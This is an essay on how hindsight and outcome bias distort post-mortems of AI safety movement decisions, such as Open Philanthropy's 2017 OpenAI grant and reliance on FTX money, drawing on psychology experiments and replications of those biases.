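# Hindsight and outcome bias in post-mortems of AI safety decisions

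## Why known results make past AI safety decisions hard to judge

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, funders, advocates and organisations who work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It has no central authority, so when critics write that the movement made a mistake, they usually mean that one foundation, one board or a few dozen researchers did. Several of its larger decisions now have a reputation as blunders, and critics often add that the people responsible rushed because they thought time was short. In a post-mortem, someone looks back at such a decision once the result is known and works out how people made it and what followed.

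Much of this argument concerns four decisions. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, in a partnership that gave the foundation's director a seat on OpenAI's board. AI safety organisations later came to rely on money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022; *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI* puts FTX money for the AI laboratory Anthropic alone at $500 million. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within a week. In 2024, safety advocates backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it.

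The people who write the post-mortems are seldom neutral. Richard Ngo (2026) began a five-part retrospective, *What just happened*, on a field he has worked in for years. He concedes that readers could suspect him of promoting his own interests, since he now works on agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) and one of his complaints is that funders gave that work too little. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, has defended the 2017 grant in forum comments. He has a stake in how the grant is judged, but he also has access to the old correspondence. Forum critics write many of the other post-mortems. A few criticised the decision early, including Hoffman (2017), whose *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* attacked the grant within weeks of its announcement. His argument, whatever its flaws, was not influenced by knowledge of the result.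 There are also outside investigators, such as the writers Sebastian Mallaby and Karen Hao, whom Ngo cites in the second part of his retrospective.

For *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* (2024), Euan McLean asked 17 AI safety experts about the movement's big mistakes, past or current. They named many, from too much abstract theory to too much closeness with the leading AI companies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a summary of the same interviews, reports that there was no consensus and that the focus varied a lot from person to person.

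This disagreement affects whom people should trust and fund now. Ngo argues that the movement set out to advance safety faster than raw AI capability, mostly did the reverse, and gained power along the way. He argues that this should lower everyone's trust in how it will use that power next. He also thinks its members now trust Anthropic too much, as they once did OpenAI. So an argument about a company in 2026 relies partly on a verdict about a 2017 grant. And if Open Philanthropy backed the wrong people then, perhaps somebody else should choose the grantees now. If the verdict comes partly from knowing how things turned out, the conclusions drawn from it share that flaw.

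### Three questions inside one verdict

"They were in a hurry, and anyone could see how it would end" is an ordinary thing to say about a failed grant. It answers three questions at once:

- Could anyone have foreseen the result?
- Was the choice sound, on what people knew when they made it?
- Did a belief that time was short cause the error?

The answers to these questions can differ. A funder may see a one-in-five chance of disaster and still be right to go ahead, if the benefits in the other four cases are large enough. A funder with a whole year to think may still choose terribly. Knowing the outcome also tends to distort a reviewer's answer to each question in a different way.

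People who know how a decision turned out tend to see the result as more foreseeable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this tendency, called hindsight bias, experimentally in 1975. In a post-mortem, it makes a laboratory's choice to put growth ahead of safety look inevitable when it was only possible beforehand.

People judging whether a decision was sound are prone to outcome bias, which means rating the same decision, made on the same information, as better or worse because of how it turned out. It is easily confused with hindsight bias, since both begin with learning the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated the two by stating the odds. They described a 55-year-old man with chest pain and a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of the people who have it. His physician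 goes ahead. A reader who learns that the man died might come to think that death had been likelier than 8% and rate the physician lower for that reason, which is hindsight bias. A reader who accepts the 8% and still rates the physician lower is showing outcome bias, which is what Baron and Hershey found. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), their 20 students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

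The experiment had only twenty students, but the effect appeared again in three others, including one with simple money gambles where nobody could suspect a hidden fact. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, even though all seven had shown the bias. A reviewer's sincere promise to ignore the result therefore does little to protect the review from bias.

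The remedy, in principle, is to judge a decision ex ante, on what people could know before the result, and to keep that separate from judging it ex post, with the result known. *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column for statisticians in Amstat News, illustrates the difference with a series of measurements that suddenly jumps to a new level at step 50. A forecaster who predicts each step from the data so far will keep predicting the old level for a few steps and then catch up. A statistician who later fits a smooth curve to all the data gets a line that rises through the jump. The forecaster's method may have been good, and it looks bad only when compared with a curve that required later data.

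Decision quality means how well a choice used the information, options and time available when someone made it. Judging it ex ante is a stricter test than it sounds, and decisions can still fail it. Nine of McLean's interviewees thought the movement had leaned too heavily on certain theoretical arguments, and some said the same of its research. Evan Hubinger, another interviewee, replied that when much of the very theoretical research took place, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. Because this defence is ex ante, pointing out that theory later lost would not answer it. One reader of McLean's post answered it by naming experiments that researchers could have run years earlier, including attacks on Go-playing programs soon after the 2017 release of Leela Zero, an open-source one. Whether or not the reader is right, this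 is the right kind of objection because it points to an option that existed at the time.

Judging a past decision depends as much on the options available at the time as on the information. One commenter on Ngo's retrospective suggested that advancing AI capabilities was much easier than advancing safety, and that drawing attention to powerful AI would inevitably make some people race to build it. If so, the commenter argued, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake, because there may have been no feasible way to get a better ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. A critic who calls the choice unsound therefore has to say what the better choice was.

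The last explanation is urgency, the claim that a decision went wrong because the people who made it believed time was short. This explanation is prone to the narrative fallacy, which is taking a coherent story about past events as proof of what caused them. Fear of running out of time makes a very coherent story because it connects a motive and a deadline to the failure. Ngo argues that people who feel they must have an impact soon become scared of failing and narrow their vision. But he explains Open Philanthropy's early grants mainly by deference to prestigious institutions, which doesn't require urgency. Both causes may have operated. However, a story about urgency may be just as coherent with another cause in its place, in which case its coherence is not evidence for either cause.

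### One grant followed into two results

In a hypothetical case, a foundation has a week to decide on a $2 million grant to a new laboratory that plans to build tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. The deadline is real because the lease and the job offers lapse on Friday.

Suppose the foundation's officer uses the week. She rings three people who have worked with the founder, has a sceptic spend a day looking for ways the tests could help companies build more powerful models instead of safer ones, and confirms that the engineers in the proposal have agreed to come. She writes down a 70% chance of usable tests within two years. She judges that another month of enquiry would tell her little and would lose the staff, so she approves the grant. In one version of the future, the tests work and two AI developers adopt them. In another, the founder falls seriously ill in the spring, the laboratory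 closes within the year, and its engineers go off to speed up product development at an AI company. The two versions are identical up to the Friday. If her 70% was right, three in ten such grants fail, and the second version is one of those failures.

Now suppose a different officer meets the founder at dinner on Monday, likes him, and signs on Tuesday without calling anyone. A single call would have revealed that the engineers had never agreed to join. This decision can also lead to either outcome.

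| | Developers adopt the tests | The laboratory closes within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision: the officer spends the week on checks that could change her mind | Deserved win: the bet comes in | Bad beat: the founder falls ill, which no phone call could have revealed |
| Unsound decision: the officer signs on Tuesday and checks nothing | Dumb luck: the founder happens to find other engineers in time | Just deserts: the engineers never arrive, as one call would have shown |

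The names of the four combinations come from an Amstat News article, which adds that poker players call grading a decision by its outcome "resulting". This amounts to reading the table by column, while decision analysts read it by row.

Post-mortems usually start from bad outcomes, because failures prompt reviews. As Baron and Hershey remark, we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. So the careless officer whose grant happened to succeed will probably never face one, and she may even get a bigger budget. Amstat News regards dumb luck, where a bad decision turns out well, as the most damaging combination, because the reward arrives before anyone has noticed the flaw. Econlib (2015) describes a man who bought a house just after starting work as a consultant, came close to disaster when the work dried up, and sold a couple of years later for a $100,000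 profit. Many people would call that a good decision, but Econlib's test is whether he would choose to do it again and again, accepting the occasional bad outcome.

Both officers had the same one-week deadline, and the careless one had three days left over. The deadline was present in all four combinations, including the deserved win, so a reviewer who finds a failed grant and a short deadline in the same file can't conclude from that alone that the deadline caused the failure.

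### Why poker and medicine are easier

We can see both futures for the invented grant, but only one for a real grant. Poker players and physicians also see only one future for each decision, but they have other ways to judge it.

A poker player can work out the odds, learns the result within minutes and will soon face a similar hand. Annie Duke, the professional whose story opens the Amstat News column, belonged to a group of top players who discussed every difficult hand under a strict rule that whoever described it couldn't reveal what they did or how it turned out. That works because the others haven't seen the hand. AI safety researchers in 2026 already know what followed the 2017 grant, so nobody can describe it to them without the outcome affecting how they hear it.

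In medicine, the substitute is a large number of patients. The 8% in Baron and Hershey's story is the kind of figure that comes from watching many people go through the same operation. They compare learning from results to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck, where each card gives a little evidence about the proportion of red ones. This method needs a run of similar decisions, and they say explicitly that a single decision isn't enough. The AI safety movement's big decisions are far too dissimilar to form such a run. A foundation buying influence at a laboratory, a board sacking a chief executive and a campaign for a state law are three different kinds of decision. One commenter on McLean's interviews called a dataset of two points essentially worthless for drawing trends, and suggested treating each case as a case study and asking whether it reveals an underlying mechanism that is likely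 to persist. That seems right, but it relies heavily on the reviewer's account of the mechanism, and that account is open to the narrative fallacy.

The results of these decisions also take so long to emerge that it is still unclear whether some of them turned out well or badly. Ngo published his verdict nine years after the OpenAI grant, and even he declines to take a strong view on whether AI will go well or badly. Five of McLean's 17 interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, though the other twelve didn't necessarily disagree, since the subject did not come up in every interview. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI's existence might be good on balance, because its widely released models gave the world experience of AI and made policymakers pay attention. People who disagree about that will disagree about whether the 2017 grant even had a bad result,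 before they consider whether it was a good decision.

Judging a past decision also requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened had someone made a different choice. In medicine, nobody learns how a patient who died in surgery would have fared without it. To study how the result of the option not chosen affects judgments, Baron and Hershey had to use gambles, where that result is visible. A physician can at least look at similar patients who declined the operation, but there is no comparable case for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, Moskovitz gave "effectively 0%" to the possibility that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant, and thought the most likely difference was an earlier round of fundraising. Another participant replied that this kind of research is so unpredictable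 that the extra money might have paid for the experiment that mattered. Ngo rejected the counterfactual framing, arguing that if two groups are both pushing towards something bad, neither is excused by the fact that either one alone would have been enough.

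## How a known result comes to look foreseeable

After a failure, it is easy to say that somebody should have seen it coming. Psychologists have tested for decades how well people can judge this once they know the result. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on the subject. They open with a patient who sues her physician for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has seen a later X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have spotted it. Like the second physician, anyone who now reviews the AI safety movement's dealings with FTX already knows the outcome.

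### One war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that began this research. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only 12,000 men, but they fought bravely and knew the mountains, while the British commanders were used to fighting on plains. One group of students read the passage with no ending. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that presented one of four endings as true. Each group got a different ending, so three of the four read a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

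| Ending | Average estimate from students who read no ending | Average estimate from students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each of these groups had only 20 students, but Fischhoff repeated the exercise with other students and three other stories, one about a near-riot in Atlanta and two about psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who read an ending rated it more likely than students who read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Ratings rose for false endings as well as true ones, so the students can't simply have been noticing that the passage supported what really happened.

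The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage included the line that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a second group that read the war story, students who thought the British had won rated this line's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. This matters for post-mortems because people who list warning signs already know the ending when they judge which facts are relevant.

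An obvious objection is that a result is itself evidence. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) give the example of an urn of red and blue balls. After two red draws and two blue ones, the estimated chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If that ball is blue, the estimate should rise (to 4/7, or about 57%, if every proportion was equally likely at the start). Similarly, a student who learns that the British won may reasonably conclude that they were stronger than the passage suggested. Nobody can calculate how large that adjustment should be for a war that happened once, as Fischhoff admitted.

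His second experiment avoids the problem by asking a question that has a right answer. Eighty students read the stories with endings attached and were told to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. If they could do this, their estimates would match those of the students who hadn't known. Their estimates were higher in 13 of 16 comparisons. The average excess was 9.2 points, so telling people to ignore the ending removed very little of its effect. In the war story, the estimate for a British victory hardly changed this time, going from 29.4% to 29.8%, and Fischhoff could think of no reason except sampling error. But for one ending of the Atlanta story, the estimate more than doubled, from 11.3% to 24.6%.

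In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the ending. Those who had read an ending credited the others with too much foresight in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. A critic who writes that a foundation's staff "must have realised" what would happen is making the same kind of guess.

### Forecasts that people misremember

Those experiments compared different groups of people, so they don't show anyone misremembering their own past opinion. Fischhoff and Beyth tested for that in 1972, when President Nixon was about to visit China and the Soviet Union. They asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible events on each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Some time after the trips, they asked the same students, without warning, to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten.

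For events the students believed had happened, about three quarters of them mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed hadn't happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The study has weaknesses, since only 53% of the students who made predictions were in class for the second questionnaire, and the difference between 67% and 84% falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the finding is a problem for anyone who relies on interviews. Someone who says in 2026 that they had serious doubts about FTX in 2021 may be sincere and still remember stronger doubts than they had.

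### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components, and they attach a short phrase to each.

The first is distorted memory, or "I said it would happen". Part of the cause is ordinary forgetting, where people can't recall their old estimate and fall back on what they know now. A larger part is what psychologists call knowledge updating. When people learn a result, they connect it to what they already know, and the facts that fit it become easier to recall. Roese and Vohs cite an experiment in which people learned that a company's share price had gone up or down and then wrote down their thoughts about the shares. Most of these thoughts agreed with the result they had learned.

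The second component is a belief in inevitability, or "it had to happen". It comes from sensemaking, the search for an explanation that ties events together. A better story strengthens the bias. A surprising result can also strengthen it, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Drawing on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, Roese and Vohs add that people accept that many causes could lead to many results in the future, but when they look back, they start from the one result that occurred and trace it to a few causes. They overlook all the cases where the same causes led to other results. A reviewer may notice that a failed funder was young, overconfident and loosely supervised, without asking how many successful funders were the same.

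The third component is foreseeability, or "I knew it would happen". This is a belief about one's own abilities, whereas inevitability is a belief about the world. Foreseeability depends partly on how easily the result now makes sense, because people mistake that ease for a sign that the result was likely all along. It also depends on motives, since people like to see the world as predictable and to avoid blame.

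It helps to separate the three kinds of claim because each needs different evidence. Suppose someone says of FTX's founder, "I warned people about him, an exchange like that was bound to fail, and I could tell it was a fraud." An old email could confirm the warning. To show that such an exchange was bound to fail, the speaker would need to count similar exchanges that survived. The claim about fraud needs a dated statement that mentions fraud, and the email may well have been about something else.

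Roese and Vohs arrange the components in a hierarchy, with foreseeability resting on inevitability and inevitability on memory, but say the evidence for this is sparse. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) treats the components as independent, and its results are hard to fit into a simple hierarchy. Groß and Bayen played recordings of 16 everyday situations to 46 younger and 45 older adults, who rated on scales from 0 to 100 how well they could foresee the outcome, how fixed it already was, and how well or badly they expected things to turn out. The participants then heard the situations again with good or bad endings, and repeated the ratings from memory or in the past tense.

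Participants' memories of their expectations shifted towards the ending by 7.2 points, as usual. But their ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and those of inevitability by 8.5, which is the reverse of hindsight bias. Both fell further after bad endings. Groß and Bayen suggest that participants were optimistic to begin with and couldn't build an explanation because the recordings included no reasons for the endings. The study had no control situations without endings, so some of the change may not be due to outcomes. Unlike those recordings, a post-mortem gives a full set of causes along with the bad ending, so on this account its readers should be especially prone to think that the ending was inevitable.

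People's stake in a result also affects the direction of the bias. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* (Li, Guo and Hwang, 2025) describes earlier work on business students who showed hindsight bias about their own successes and their rivals' failures, but not about their own failures or their rivals' successes. In the paper's own study of 84 Korean footballers, winners later recalled being slightly more confident of winning than they had said before the match, and losers recalled being slightly less confident. The shifts were between about half a point and three points out of 100. If the same pattern holds for AI safety, we should expect a movement's critics to overstate how foreseeable its failures were. Its leaders may sincerely understate it, so their testimony isn't a neutral correction.

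### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault et al., 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know the result will rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it, compared with 50% if there were no bias. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17 and described the effect as small. That correlation converts to roughly 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are closer than they look.

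Both meta-analyses also found that the size of the effect depends on the material. Almanac-style questions, such as the distance between two cities, produce larger effects than real events or case histories. A reviewer of real decisions should therefore expect a smaller effect than the overall average, at least for the brief judgements these studies measure.

Direct replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 paper, one of which succeeded. That one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also repeated a 1977 study in which people who had learned the result of a scientific experiment judged how likely the same result was to occur again. That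 replication had 608 participants and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

The other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, failed. One found no significant difference between judgements made with and without the result. The other, a preregistered study (its researchers published their plan before collecting data), concluded that the original has low replicability. A non-significant result can mean that the effect is absent or that the sample was too small to detect it. Publication bias may also have inflated the older averages, since only 12 of the 95 studies in the 2004 meta-analysis were unpublished. Still, it is hard to dismiss a close replication that found a large effect with 890 people. The bias seems to be real and moderate, though not every study finds it.

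### When the question is about a precaution

A probability estimate usually does harm only when a reviewer moves from "this was likely" to "they should have done something about it". Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this step with a case about a flood. Some participants acted as officials at a hearing and decided whether a city should pay for a precaution to protect a riverside property owner. Others acted as jurors at a trial and saw parallel evidence, but in their version the flood had happened. They decided whether the city should have taken the precaution.

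Temple Law School's *WHEN A JURY EASILY PREDICTS THE PAST* (2023) reports that 24% of the participants without hindsight thought the city should hire bridge tenders for the winter as a precaution, against 56.9% of the jurors, who knew about the flood. The jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which suggests hindsight bias. But some of the gap may come from the difference between a hearing and a trial, since a juror has an injured person to think about and is asked to find fault.

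Even with that caveat, the result is the closest laboratory match to a post-mortem. Three quarters of the people who judged beforehand thought skipping the precaution was acceptable, while most of those who judged afterwards called the same choice negligent. A jury could therefore easily have found against the city even if the city had taken a vote in advance and followed it.

### What people could have known about FTX

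Sam Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 and the FTX exchange in 2019. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many AI safety donors and researchers come from it. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which quickly became a large funder of AI safety work and lasted nine months. FTX had let Alameda use customer deposits, and when customers rushed to withdraw their money that November, about $8 billion was missing. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

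People now cite a long list of warning signs, but the signs differ greatly in who could have seen them and when.

Some of the warning signs about FTX were public. People in the industry knew that Bankman-Fried owned both an exchange and a firm that traded on it, which is a plain conflict of interest. In March 2022 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, on Cowen's podcast, that he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and would keep accepting it. Someone who takes that bet ten times has about a 1 in 840 chance of having anything left. A month later he explained a type of crypto investment to the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who replied that it sounded as though Bankman-Fried was in the Ponzi business. In August the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, ordered FTX's American arm to stop suggesting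 that this insurance covered its customers.

Other signs were known to a small circle. In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in TIME that people who had worked at Alameda began warning leaders of effective altruism about Bankman-Fried in 2018. They called him dishonest and negligent, and complained of poor accounting and a refusal to adopt normal business controls. Several senior staff had demanded that he step down, and left when he refused. Some leaders who heard these warnings went on to help run or advise the Future Fund.

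The facts that prove the fraud came out only during and after the collapse. Until then, outsiders did not know that FTX's software let Alameda run up losses that would have closed any other customer's account, or that Alameda had spent depositors' money, though a few of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues did. The news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's weak balance sheet on 2 November 2022, nine days before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

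The public signs fitted a man who took big risks and was careless about rules, but none pointed specifically to theft. Such a man might just as easily have lost his fortune on a bad trade, paid a large fine, or stayed rich. The remark about doubling the world's value now reads almost like a confession, but in March 2022 it sounded like a philosophical puzzle from someone who enjoyed them. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that a signal is always clear after the event but beforehand is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

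The private warnings are more serious, because they concerned honesty and bookkeeping and came from people who had watched him work. Alter's sources were speaking after the collapse, when memory tends to shift towards the result, so notes and messages from 2018 would be better evidence than their recollections. But several of them had resigned in 2018, four years before the collapse, so hindsight can't have created their distrust. The resignations don't show that they foresaw what followed, and Alter reports that none of them had anticipated a fraud on this scale.

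### Investors, and the search for the right failure

Defenders of the movement point out that professional investors missed the fraud at FTX too. In January 2022 investors valued the company at $32 billion. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, spent about eight months examining the business, including its audited accounts, and later wrote off its $275 million investment. If investors with accountants, lawyers and a large sum at risk found nothing, it seems unfair to expect more from a charity that had received a grant.

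This is a strong reply to anyone who says the fraud was obvious. It is weaker against the charge that movement leaders ignored what they had heard, because the investors were examining FTX's accounts and may never have heard the warnings about Alameda's founder from people who had left the firm.

The valuation is also a kind of dated forecast, as is the price of FTT, a token that FTX issued, which traded at around $25 at the start of November 2022 and below $5 a little over a week later. Both are imperfect evidence, because Alameda held a great deal of FTT and had good reason to support its price, and a high valuation allows for some chance of total failure as long as success would pay enough. Still, they suggest that most people who could have profited from expecting a collapse didn't expect one. To outweigh this evidence, a critic would want a statement from before November 2022 that names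 FTX, describes what would go wrong, and gives at least a rough probability. A general dislike of cryptocurrency isn't enough, since someone who predicted disaster for every exchange would have been wrong about most of them.

Fischhoff's first experiment gives a rough idea of how much to discount confidence expressed after the fact. Learning a result roughly doubled its perceived odds on average, and the largest increase was by a factor of 3.5. Suppose a careful observer in mid-2022 would have put the chance of FTX collapsing within a year at 5% (an invented figure). Doubling the odds brings that to about 9%, and multiplying them by 3.5 brings it to about 16%. Both are far from obvious, so when people say that anyone could have seen the collapse coming, hindsight bias of the size he measured probably doesn't account for all of their confidence. They may have had better information than most,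 or they may have absorbed years of news coverage that fits the events into one story, which explains the result much more fully than a sentence at the end of a passage.

Another defence is that nobody would have known which risk to investigate. Before the collapse, fraud at FTX was one of many things that could have gone badly wrong for the movement. Another major donor might have lost interest, a leading organisation might have had a scandal, or a government might have turned hostile. To catch this failure in advance, a reviewer would have had to investigate all the others that seemed equally likely, and most of that effort would have found nothing. In hindsight, we consider only the investigation that would have found the fraud, so we underestimate the effort needed to catch it.

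Cowen took the opposite view within days of the bankruptcy. In his blog post *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), he observed that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. He thought this a reason to doubt their ability to predict existential risks in general. That inference seems too quick, because detecting a concealed fraud takes different skills from assessing a technology. But the criticism holds up in one respect, which is that the movement had more at stake than an investor. Sequoia Capital, another backer, told its clients that FTX made up less than 3% of the fund that held most of its stake. An investor with that exposure can lose its whole investment and carry on, but an AI safety group that depended on the Future Fund for salaries could not carry on without it.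 The movement had also lent Bankman-Fried its good name, so its reputation was at greater risk than any investor's. A larger potential loss justifies more effort to look for warning signs, so the fact that Temasek missed the fraud doesn't settle how hard the movement should have looked.

### Predicting fraud and planning for a lost funder

Much of the argument about FTX conflates everyone's failure to predict the fraud with many organisations' failure to plan for losing the money, whatever the cause. When the Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had hired people because of those promises, and others worried that the bankruptcy court would demand back money they had already spent.

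Planning for the loss of a large donor didn't require anyone to suspect a crime. Suppose there were twenty independent ways for the donor's money to disappear within a couple of years, each with a 2% chance. No single one would be worth a long investigation, but the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how the argument that many failures were equally likely counts against the people who rely on it. Having more ways to lose a funder makes it harder to guess which one will happen, but it also strengthens the case for preparing for the loss.

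The evidence for that risk was also public at the time. Bankman-Fried's wealth consisted largely of shares in his own companies and of crypto tokens, and Bitcoin had lost more than 80% of its value between late 2017 and late 2018. Several large crypto lenders failed in the summer of 2022. These facts were enough to show that his fortune could shrink a great deal within a year, even to someone who knew nothing about his character.

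Kamin and Rachlinski's result also applies to the verdict that the movement was guilty of the second failure. People who say "They should have kept reserves" are judging a precaution when they already know what happened next. The fair test is whether a sensible trustee in spring 2022 would have kept them. Money held in reserve doesn't fund research, and a three-person group with a one-year grant had little room to save. A larger organisation that was about to double its staff on one donor's promise had cheaper options, such as hiring more slowly, asking for the money up front, or looking for a second donor before signing a lease. The criticism seems fair for organisations like that even without hindsight, but it mostly isn't for the small group.

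The leaders who had heard the warnings from Alameda are a separate case. They had reason to check how the business kept its books, to be slower to vouch for Bankman-Fried in public, and perhaps to tell grant recipients that the money was less certain than it looked, but what they knew was not evidence of theft. Whether they should have taken these modest steps depends on how specific the warnings were and how much anyone did to check them.

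Reviewers can judge the decisions of 2022 by the information available at the time and still learn from what followed. Roese and Vohs consider it entirely proper to use knowledge of a result to guide present and future choices. An AI safety organisation that relies on a single donor today knows how quickly the Future Fund vanished, so a later reviewer could fairly hold it to a stricter standard than organisations that did the same in 2022.

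## When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

People judge a decision by its result even when they know the true odds. The students in Baron and Hershey's study knew that the bypass operation kills 8% of patients, yet they rated the physician lower when the patient died than when he lived. Each student rated both versions of the case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it is.

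In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reran the case with 692 people from an online labour market and showed each person only one version.

| Who chose the operation | Average rating when it succeeded | Average rating when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The scale runs from −3 to 3. In the original study, 2 meant "correct, all things considered" and 0 meant that operating and not operating were equally good. So a failed operation lowered the rating of the physician's decision most of the way from 2 to 0.

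These participants may have a defence. The case includes a death rate but not whether the physician checked for other illnesses or asked the man what he wanted, and a failure is some evidence that he didn't. That would explain why physicians' ratings fell more than patients' did. But the patient's rating fell too, and he presumably knew little beyond the 8%. Baron and Hershey had already tried to rule out this explanation in a later experiment, by telling 29 students that the physician knew nothing relevant that they didn't, and that other staff carried out the operation. The bias persisted, though it was only about 0.3 points when converted to the original scale, compared with 0.7 across all the cases in their first experiment. The comparison is rough because the cases weren't identical. Still, some of what looks like bias in the simpler version may be a reasonable guess about missing facts.

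Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether the result ought to count. Only 44 said it definitely or probably shouldn't, and even they gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. That is a difference of 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Nearly all of Baron and Hershey's students rejected the use of results when asked, but most of this larger group accepted it. A reviewer who bans results from a post-mortem is therefore asking readers to give up something they believe in.

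People can even prefer the worse decision-maker. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined a classmate drawing cards on behalf of them both, with each red card winning them $20 apiece. The classmate drew first from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it and a black card is a reason to leave, so the classmate was right to switch after losing but wrong to switch after winning. Yet when both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them again and 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. The rest didn't change their minds.

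It is less clear whether failure lowers ratings or success raises them, because neither the bypass study nor its replication included people who saw no result. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* (Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues, 2019) added that comparison in a study of 46 parents, who rated other parents' decisions to ignore expert advice. In some situations, good results distorted the ratings more than bad ones did. *Hindsight wisdom* (1995), a study of Israeli army officers who judged military decisions, found the opposite. If success does inflate ratings, reviewing only failures leaves much of the bias unaddressed.

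The parents' ratings also varied with the type of decision. A decision about a child's sports scored 5.2 out of 7 when it went well and 2.8 when it went badly. Refusing a vaccine scored 1.8 and 1.3. The smaller gap could mean that people with a firm view of a choice pay less attention to how it turned out, or just that a rating so close to the bottom of the scale has little room to fall.

### Shots that hit the post

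Imaginary cases leave some doubt about how people judge when careers depend on their judgment. In real cases, successful people are often better at their jobs, so rewarding them may be reasonable. To show that people reward luck, a researcher needs cases where luck alone separated success from failure.

Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied football shots that hit the post, where a few centimetres decide whether the ball bounces in or out. The Conversation's *Skill vs luck* reports that 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 stayed out. The researchers matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the pitch. According to UTS (2019), Page's university, the scorers and non-scorers didn't differ significantly in average performance. Yet journalists and fans rated the scorers higher, and coaches gave them more playing time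 in the next match. The effect was larger when the goal was critical to the result and when the player was up and coming.

The coaches had presumably watched the match, so they saw far more of what they were judging than most critics of a grant see of the decision behind it. The scorers did not play better afterwards, so the coaches were not responding to a hidden improvement in form.

As Aiyer and colleagues summarise it, *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* found that basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that they can learn almost nothing from it. After a failed project, an organisation can likewise abandon a method that was working. Hong and Henrich's *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (2026) similarly found in experiments that people attributed success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance.

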